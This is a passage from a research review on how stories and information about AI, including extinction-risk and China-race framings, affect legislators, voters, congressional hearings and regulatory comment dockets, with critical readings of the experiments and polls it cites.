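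Offices in more professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more with both stories and expert information. So did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the first finding, because the legislatures with the least access to information are also the hardest to reach. Neither finding comes from random assignment. States with and without AI laws may differ in many other ways, and offices with more staff have more people who might click.

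### What a click can show

A click shows that somebody in the legislator's office, possibly an aide, wanted to know more. Attending a webinar takes more time, so it is probably better evidence of interest. Both measure attention rather than opinion. A legislator who thinks worries about facial recognition are overblown may open the story about Williams to rebut it, while one already convinced that China is a threat may see no need to read about it. One frame could therefore get more clicks than another but change fewer minds.

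The experiment predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, almost a year after the webinar. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), a dissertation dated June 2022, already reports the main result. Most legislators had probably heard little about AI in 2021, but by late 2026 they had heard a great deal. If offices in states without AI laws engaged more partly because the topic was new to them, the same emails would probably get less engagement now.

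Neither frame mentioned extinction. The ethics frame concerned harms such as wrongful arrest, which have already happened and which a legislator can picture. A claim that AI could kill everyone within ten years is much less familiar and harder to check. It might attract more attention for that reason, or it might lead an aide to delete the email. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

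Later research on officials and AI has mostly addressed different questions. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a conjoint experiment on AI governance in South Korea's National Assembly, presented in 2025, and a related paper under review that draws on legislative staff and policy experts. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented policies whose features vary at random, such as how strict a rule is or which agency enforces it. This is useful for learning which policies officials prefer, but it does not test whether a story changes their preferences. Neither does a survey of 129 state legislators by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

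### Briefings on real bills

Experiments on veterans' affairs, a subject far from AI, provide evidence that information can change what legislators do, and not only what they read. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes these experiments, which took place in an unnamed southern state where Zelizer was an intern for a bipartisan caucus on veterans' affairs. The legislature had part-time members and few staff, and it no longer had a committee on veterans, so a well-prepared intern could plausibly tell members something they didn't know.

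The first experiment, in 2015, covered 76 legislators and 16 bills. Zelizer randomly chose four bills for each legislator and explained them in a private meeting, with a one-page report on each bill's purpose, cost and effect on existing law. One bill would have stopped officer-training courses from using up a student's scholarship. The briefings left out what party leaders or interest groups wanted, so any effect would come from information rather than pressure. The main outcome was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to a colleague's bill.

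Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimates that a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate by 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. That is roughly one extra cosponsorship for every 20 times a legislator was briefed on a bill.

One bill contained a drafting error bad enough to provoke powerful interest groups, and the briefings criticized it. The sponsor later fixed the error. Of the legislators who were not briefed on this bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Among those who were briefed, the figures were 16 and 17 percentage points lower. Only about 19 legislators had heard about the flaw, and the cosponsorship result is statistically weak. Still, the vote is the most direct sign in any of these experiments that information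 can change a recorded decision.

The briefings worked best on legislators whose ideology already inclined them towards a bill and did little to persuade the rest. Zelizer notes that better information may increase polarisation because it helps members see which bills suit them. If briefings on AI work the same way, one about the race with China might give an official who already distrusts regulation a good reason to oppose a testing rule, without changing the vote of a colleague who likes regulation.

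Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and found that briefing one legislator also affected the legislator who shared their office. The dissertation puts the effect on the officemate at nearly 80% of the direct effect. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer gives a later estimate of about 60%. Christian Fong, a political scientist interviewed in the same programme, found a similar pattern in Congress without an experiment. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. Someone promoting a narrative about AI may therefore need to persuade only the few members whom others consult on technology.

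Zelizer warns against applying the estimates to contested or prominent issues, where legislators already know more and have firmer views. In most statehouses in 2021, AI was perhaps as low-profile and uncontested as veterans' scholarships, but it no longer is. The briefings also contained technical facts about particular bills, without story elements such as a villain or an ending. They are therefore evidence that information influences legislators, but provide little evidence about narratives.

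### The same facts from a lobbyist

Zelizer's briefings came from someone who worked for the legislature, but most people who tell lawmakers about AI have a product to sell or a cause to advance. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) used four experiments with three lobbyists to test whether this difference matters.

The first took place in the same southern legislature, with 81 members. Some were randomly assigned to hear about veterans' bills from a legislative staffer, and others to hear the same information from an outside advocate. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members and had interviewed some of them on a public-access television show. The staffer raised support for the bills by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate had no detectable effect.

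In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators at a time in a northeastern state and asked them to tweet in support of education spending. Including research with the request made no difference, nor did repeating the experiment the following year. In the last experiment, no legislator tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had emailed them.

Camp and colleagues point out that cheap talk theory predicts results like these if legislators thought the lobbyists' aims were extreme. A chipmaker warning about China or a campaign group warning about extinction may face the same problem. The think tank in the AI experiment was nonpartisan, and a company that sent the same six emails might have done worse.

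Still, the evidence is weaker than one might expect from four experiments. With 24 legislators and four bills for each, the advocate had only 96 chances to change a legislator's mind, so an effect of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. Tweets are also an odd measure of influence, since many lobbyists prefer to work in private. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when members are choosing what to work on or drafting the text. They also cite an experiment in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only if the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner.

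### One patient or 20% of patients

Lobbyists for any cause have to decide whether to lead with an individual case or with statistics. *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025) compared the two in a survey of about 300 elected officials in Chile, 93% of them local politicians.

Half the officials read that a patient named Jorge had been treated badly at a public hospital, but that only about 1% of its users complained. The other half read that Jorge's treatment had been excellent, but that about 20% of users complained. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first group gave the hospital an average of 4.3. The second group gave it 6.8, despite reading that about 20 times as many users complained. Chilean citizens who read the same texts reacted similarly.

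Cruz's design cannot establish the paper's conclusion that politicians ignore statistics, because each text combined a story with a figure that pointed the other way. The 2.5-point difference is therefore the effect of the story minus the effect of the figure. If the complaint rate alone would have moved ratings by 1 point, the story must have moved them by 3.5. The figures may also have seemed less striking to the officials than to the researcher. Cruz reports that about 17% of patients at municipal health services are dissatisfied, so an official who knew this would have found 20% fairly ordinary.

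In a second test, officials read either about one man's bad experience with the tax service or about the percentage of users who complained, and later wrote down what they remembered. Those who read the story scored 0.79 for recall on a scale from 0 to 2, and the others scored 0.59. The third test asked officials which of two newspaper articles they would read. Presenting a topic through a victim's words made no significant difference to their choice, which agrees with the AI experiment, where stories were no better than expert information at getting attention. Stories may have their advantage after people start reading. However, Cruz measured reactions within minutes, to an invented case about which the officials had no other advice.

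Statistics can get a politician to open a document. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 political candidates in Denmark, some of whom had never held office, and offered each a tailored report. They randomly assigned which of four kinds of information the report highlighted. According to Poliscidata's *Why Politicians Click*, 26.9% of candidates opened the report when it featured statistics about a problem and 26.5% did so when it featured public opinion. Fewer opened it when it featured what rival parties or the news were paying attention to. None of the four versions told a personal story, so the experiment doesn't contradict Cruz.

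Some legislators may have little interest in public opinion. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most American state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought. But *How Public Opinion Information Changes Politicians' Opinions and Behavior* (Sevenans, 2021) found in a survey experiment that Belgian members of parliament who learned the public's opinions adapted their own to match. A story about AI could therefore influence legislators indirectly, by persuading voters, even if it fails to persuade legislators who hear it in person.

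### Which kinds of influence have support

Experiments on AI policy give direct evidence that both stories and expert information help attract legislators' attention, and that a competition frame has no clear advantage over an ethics frame. The evidence that messages can change legislators' opinions comes from experiments about hospitals in Chile and public opinion in Belgium. The evidence that they can change public positions and votes comes from factual briefings that a trusted insider gave on uncontroversial bills. None of these experiments tested whether a message changes the wording of a rule.

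No experiment of this kind has tested the catastrophic-risk narrative. None has varied who tells legislators a story about AI, for example by having some hear it from a developer and others from an independent scientist. The experiments also gave legislators one side's message at a time, or one message with a figure attached, whereas a member of Congress may well hear about extinction risk and competition with China on the same day.

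An experiment on Congress would also have a small sample. Suppose researchers briefed half of its 535 members on a single AI bill that 10% would otherwise cosponsor, and the briefing had the same 5-point effect as Zelizer's. The result would fall short of the usual standard of statistical significance about half the time. Zelizer avoided this problem by pooling 16 similar bills, but Congress seldom has that many AI bills similar enough to pool.

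## Experiments and polls on the public

Researchers can recruit members of the public by the thousand, so they know much more about the effect of AI narratives on voters than on legislators. Voters' reactions matter here mainly because politicians may listen to voters. They are also relevant to a common criticism of the catastrophic-risk narrative, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

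### Extinction and present harms

The editors of *Nature* made this criticism in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The British House of Lords was more concerned about officials, and warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

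*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether these narratives distract the public. The first ran in the United States in February 2024, the second in the United States and Britain that May, and the third in the United States in June. Three groups read five headlines, each followed by a few opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

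Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Reading headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

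| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after reading about extinction | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
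| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction charge. That fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The two impact results average a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero with samples of this size. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

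This is good evidence that reading about extinction from AI does not make people worry less about its present harms, at least in the minutes afterwards. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because a participant can rate both dangers higher, whereas someone with one evening a month for campaigning has to choose between them. The questions also reminded everyone of present harms, which a newspaper full of extinction stories would not do. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title when she said, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

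The experiments do not address the House of Lords' worry. A committee has a limited number of hearing days and an agency has a fixed budget, so time or money spent on extinction may well leave less for hiring software, even if no voter cares less about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Anyone who claims that institutions are distracted still has to show that talk of extinction caused the neglect. One version of the claim is that such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction.

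### One sentence, one article, one hour

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had small effects, and a single sentence seems to have even smaller ones. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment from 2021, support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity". Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

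In May 2024, researchers tested how mock news articles affected about 3,000 Americans' views of AI. One group read a 426-word article on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length on the same subjects that stressed errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. The positive article raised them by 0.40 and 0.24. The negative article also raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one did not reduce it.

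On this evidence, bad news about AI changes opinions more than good news does. But the effect on opinions about regulation was small even though readers saw only one side of the argument, and the article was mostly about harms much more immediate than extinction. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the figures describe people who paid attention, unlike many voters who come across a story about AI.

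*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a much longer exposure by surveying the audience at an hour-long Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if its developers were largely free to proceed.

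About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That shift overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

The survey had no control group, so its results don't show whether Soares's arguments had more effect than an hour's reflection or sitting among people who agreed. The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question, without the assumption about developers, was 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. Soares also had an interest in the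 result, as both the speaker and an author of the study.

The differences within the audience may be more informative. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups are very small, but if the pattern is real, warnings of catastrophe should have less effect on lawmakers now than when the arguments were new to them.

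### Messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about competition with China in an early experiment, published in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI is a research group that studies how to govern AI. Everyone in the experiment first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

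- The first quoted a National Security Council official and said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- The second quoted Elon Musk and said that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The third gave the same warning about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed with two policies: investing more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and working hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

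That result could be due to chance. Three articles and two policies make six comparisons, and if no article had any effect, at least one comparison would still look significant about a quarter of the time. The Hawking article gave nearly the same warning and changed little. The experiment also can't show what the race narrative does by itself, because even the control group had just read that a race was beginning. This may be why the official's call to stay ahead of China had no additional effect.

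Many participants did not see cooperating with China and investing more in military AI as alternatives. Of those who wanted to cooperate, 29% also wanted more investment.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since it predates ChatGPT. Later research has asked about more specific choices. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, separates military uses of AI by how much control they leave to humans, whereas Zhang and Dafoe asked about military AI as a whole. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Participants chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation, and the preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces or policing.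 Participants in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

Americans' support for working with other countries on AI varies widely with the question asked. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 51% wanted to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. In *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026), from a University of Maryland group that looks for policies both parties' voters support, 77% favoured an international treaty on large-scale AI. In *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), 55% supported shared safety standards after reading the objection that China would "continue developing AI without restrictions". The institute campaigns for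 regulation of advanced AI, so fairness is the only obvious reason for it to include an objection that would lower the figure.

### Safety against beating China

Polls about the race itself also give different results, and much of the gap comes from which answers each organisation counted. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. The figure would have been 77% if Pew had included "somewhat important". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives 72% for a similar question, counting everyone who rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10.

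Neither question asked people to give anything up for the lead. RAND still concluded that the public appears to agree that winning should be "a top national priority", but a poll can show that only if it also asks about other priorities. Pew takes no position on AI policy. RAND does a lot of national-security research for the government, so it has some stake in public concern about China, though it paid for this survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

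When a question does set safety against the race with China, majorities usually choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. A year earlier, the same polling firm, Change Research, found that a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. The firm works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, and the article advertises the firm's data.

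The size of the majority depends on what people think they are giving up. In a Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), 80% wanted to keep safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". The question did not mention China. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American leadership in technology and would probably have preferred a different answer. Napolitan News Service (2026), which publishes its own polls as news, asked which was the bigger risk, limited regulation of AI or strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". More people chose limited regulation, but only by 43% to 33%.

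These surveys differ in more than wording, but America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 66% wanted limits on rapid AI development and 19% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. After they had considered the threat of China leading in AI, the figures were 50% and 33%. Some people may have changed their answer only because being asked again suggested that they should. Still, this is the most direct evidence in these polls that the race narrative can change opinions, at least briefly. Under the heading "how to use this data", the group tells readers that the threat "can soften support for restrictions on AI development".

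Safety campaigners choose their words in the same way. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The paper recommends mobilising people around these everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks. Both this and the advice about China are strategic framing, and neither group hides it. Both groups may also believe what they recommend saying. But someone who sees only the resulting campaign about children could easily misjudge what the campaigners fear most.

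A pollster can also change the result by changing the alternative offered to respondents. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, 71% gave priority to keeping AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" when the alternative was giving developers freedom to innovate. In the same poll, 69% preferred more safety review when the alternative was helping American companies develop AI quickly. A lobbyist could quote the first figure as evidence that voters want to win the race, and a safety group could quote the second as evidence that they want to slow down. The institute's report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives a clearer example. A ban on a new local data centre had 57% support when the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards.

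Some poll questions leave out the option the sponsor opposes. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants more oversight of AI, asked Republican voters how the government should approach risky AI systems. They could choose a safety review like the one for new drugs, government approval before release, or "neither". Someone who preferred voluntary testing could only answer "neither", which 9% chose.

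*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens and who depend on copyright for their income. Support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright was higher than agreement that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The poll did not ask respondents to choose between these goals, and many people probably hold all three views, so the ranking does not show which they would give up.

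Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested real political rhetoric by showing voters unattributed quotations. Of those surveyed, 35% agreed with David Sacks that the country must do "everything we can to help our companies win", and 21% disagreed. 60% agreed with Pope Leo that developers must cultivate moral discernment. The Sacks quotation mentions winning and cutting red tape but not China, so it omits the rival that gives the race narrative most of its persuasive force. Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption, the policy Sacks was promoting.

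### Why lawmakers may not follow

Large majorities, drawn from both parties, support regulating AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said that the government had done too little. The Program for Public Consultation found 80% support for a new federal agency to oversee AI. Its survey series covers 15 topics, and most of the policies in it were still pending in Congress in the summer of 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy fits public preferences worse than Chinese or European policy does.

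One reason may be that few people vote on the issue. In the Fox News poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but people can call many problems urgent. Toscano and Stone asked voters how they would react to a candidate with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. Candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people too literally when they say they would change their vote.

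Members of Congress also answer to particular voters. According to *Poll* (2026), a Politico story from May, Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and beating China with fewer safeguards. Among Trump's other voters, 54% chose safety even if China developed AI faster. A Republican worried about a primary challenge may care more about the first group. Super PACs for and against regulation also entered the midterm campaigns, so some candidates had reason to think about donors as well as voters.

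Lawmakers may not know what the public thinks, or agree with it. In Kalla's experiment, most state legislators did not care to learn it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most members of Congress, and most of the people who lobby them, belong to that group.

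Party leaders also have much control over what comes to a vote. Toscano and Stone report that Republican leaders twice tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass. Both attempts failed, perhaps partly because the idea was unpopular. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI. However, President Trump then signed an executive order directing officials to propose a national framework that would put little burden on AI companies. Public opinion may therefore be better at blocking a bill than at getting one passed.

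Public attention to AI tends to rise before congressional attention, but Congress can take up a subject without adopting the public's view of it. The public's view is also too general to settle what a law should say. A senator who wants voluntary tests and one who wants a licensing agency can both tell voters they support safety. None of these polls asked whether a testing rule should start at $500 million or $2 billion.

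## What lawmakers hear and repeat: hearings, public comments and messages

Experiments and polls mostly show people messages and ask for their reactions. Public records contain far more messages, and they show what officials, lobbyists and campaigners have said to one another about AI. But nobody assigned these messages at random, so when a senator and a lobbyist say the same thing, a researcher has to work out why.

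### Does Congress follow the public?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) uses Twitter data to test whether members of Congress take up AI as a topic after the public does. The data cover 2017 to 2019 and contain about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI. Members of Congress sent about 1.1 million tweets in that period, of which 1,477, or about one in 750, were about AI.

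Schiff sorted the tweets by keyword. "Privacy", "bias" or "safe" put a tweet in the ethics frame, "growth" or "invest" in the innovation frame, and "China", "military" or "arms race" in the competition frame. A tweet could fit several frames or none. Hand checks of 2,000 tweets mostly agreed with the keyword sorting, but keywords identify a tweet's subject, not its position, so a senator's tweet proposing talks with China would count under competition. Warnings of extinction had no separate category, and words such as "humanity" and "threat" would have put many of them under ethics.

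The table shows how common each frame was and how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when the public's tweets about the same thing were one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above normal. The last column gives the probability of an apparent link at least that strong if no real link existed.

| Subject | Share of public AI tweets | Share of Congress's AI tweets | Rise in Congress's tweets | Probability |
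|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 100% | 100% | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 13% | 0.15 |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 4% | 0.73 |

The 22% rise amounts to about 1.5 extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. Schiff compares this with a normal week of 6.7 tweets, but 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.4 a week, which would make the rise about 16%.

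These figures compare tweets from the same week and do not show who tweeted first. To test that, Schiff used vector autoregression, a method that forecasts several series from their own recent past and from each other's. In its simplest form, the forecast for Congress is

Congress this week = *a* + *b* × (Congress last week) + *c* × (public last week) + error.

The equation includes the *b* term because busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. If *c* is reliably different from zero, the public's earlier tweets help predict Congress's later tweets, beyond what Congress's own earlier tweets predict. A second equation tests whether Congress's tweets help predict the public's. Schiff's version used data from the previous two weeks and included *New York Times* articles as a third series.

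By this method, the public's tweets accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI, and the *Times* for 4% to 5%. Congress had almost no effect on the public. Schiff also looked at the frames separately and found a link from the public to Congress only for the innovation frame.

An appendix to the paper makes the order of events less certain. Models that used only the public's tweets from previous weeks showed no significant effect. The link is therefore mostly between tweets in the same week, and weekly totals can't show whether the public or Congress tweeted first. Vector autoregression also has to attribute changes within a week to one series or another, which may have made the public's lead look clearer than it was.

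Even if the public's tweets clearly led Congress's, that would not show that the public influenced Congress. Suppose a company releases a new AI model on a Friday. The public tweets about it within hours, while a congressional press office gets a statement approved and posts it the following week. The public's tweets would then predict Congress's, although both groups were reacting to the company. Schiff gives a similar warning and treats the result as a sign that the public and Congress pay attention to the same things.

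Schiff also expects the people in the data to be younger, more educated and more often male than the general population, and people who add #AI to a tweet may well work in the industry. This could explain why they wrote about innovation almost four times as often as about ethics, even though polls find that most Americans put safety first.

The share of Congress's AI tweets that were about competition grew from almost none in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019, and Schiff found no sign that members were following the public or the *Times* in adopting this race narrative. They may have picked it up from defence experts, as Schiff suggests, or from officials or lobbyists, none of whom are in the data. But Congress sent little more than one tweet about competition a week, so Schiff could easily have missed a modest public influence.

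### What senators and witnesses took for granted

Hearings show more directly who was talking to whom. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The subcommittee heard 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, including Sam Altman of OpenAI in May 2023.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the paper's list of witnesses supports only the weaker claim that the industry was by far the largest single group. Eight of the 21 were squarely in the industry, including three from smaller firms invited to discuss election deepfakes. Five more had partial or past ties to it, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The other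 eight were mostly academics and media executives, and no labour union or civil rights organisation testified.

Leach found that witnesses and senators shared three assumptions. The first two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop its development. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American AI companies advance American values and that strict regulation is foreign to those values. AI nationalism is closely related to the race narrative.

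Leach argues that senators took up the industry's hopes for AI and dropped its caveats. The evidence is a set of quotations from witnesses, followed by similar ones from senators. In the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not do so. In the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". The order of events fits Leach's account in this case, but almost anyone asked what a powerful technology might do would also name cancer and climate change.

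Leach puts another pair of quotes in the wrong order. The first is from William Dally of Nvidia, who told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and the second is from Senator Cory Booker, who said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third, so Booker cannot have got the phrase from Dally's testimony. Leach also gets the order wrong on China, presenting senators as taking up AI nationalism after industry witnesses had laid it out. Senator Chris Coons warned at the first hearing about AI built to reinforce the Chinese Communist Party's values, before either of the witnesses Leach quotes on rival countries had appeared.

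Leach coded the testimony alone, and is open about approaching it from theories of hidden power and of how accepted ideas about technology protect it from criticism. A researcher looking for industry-dominated assumptions will probably find some in 15 hours of hearings. Leach doesn't report how many passages expressed each assumption or how often senators rejected one. None of the quoted witnesses came from the hearings on journalism or with company insiders, where disagreement with AI companies was most likely. The quotations show that these assumptions were present and that some senators shared them, but they don't show that the assumptions dominated.

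A coder with other interests could have drawn a different list from the same hearings, perhaps including the belief that AI might soon do terrible harm. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. At the same hearing, where Bengio and Stuart Russell, another signatory of the pause letter, testified, he accepted much of the warning but not the remedy, saying of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach takes this as a belief that AI is inevitable, but it could equally have been a politician's forecast that companies and governments would never agree to stop.

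### Who brings evidence to regulators

Federal agencies turn broad laws into detailed rules. They usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite anyone to comment and consider the comments before making the rule final. They also ask for comments on plans that are not yet rules, such as the AI Action Plan, on which OpenAI commented. The file for each request is called a docket.

These comments are a natural place to look for information capture, which on one account happens when companies overwhelm agencies with technical material that nobody else has the resources to produce or check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this account on 40 dockets about AI. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing, among others, those under two pages and those from mass campaigns. They used language models to find every source each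 comment cited.

The first column below shows how many sources their model predicts in a comment of typical length. The second compares how many research articles each group cited in comments of equal length, with businesses set at 1.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 |
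| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Businesses cited sources less than every other kind of organisation did, and they mostly cited websites. This counts against the idea that companies get their way by overwhelming regulators with studies in their comments. As Tran and colleagues point out, it also fits poorly with businesses' own calls for evidence-based policy.

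Trade associations complicate the comparison because they often speak for the same businesses. They cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual firms, and government documents at about twice the rate. A company may leave the legal argument to its association and use its own comment to describe its products. Counting only the companies' comments would then underestimate how much evidence the industry supplied.

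Comparing comments at equal length also ignores differences in volume, which are one concern of people who worry about information capture. If a company sends 80 pages and a charity sends eight, the agency has far more to read from the company even if the charity cites more sources per page. Businesses also sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

Citations are also a poor measure of dependence. When a developer describes an internal test that nobody else has seen, there may be no published source to cite. Few citations could therefore mean either that a company had little to tell the agency or that the agency would have to take the company's word for what it said.

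Tran and colleagues' data don't support their strong distinction between civil society organisations as "honest brokers", which widen the choices in front of regulators, and businesses as "issue advocates", which narrow them. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and a campaign group can cite 40 studies that all favour its preferred law. The figures on self-citation give a better reason to distrust broad labels. The 38 organisations that made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

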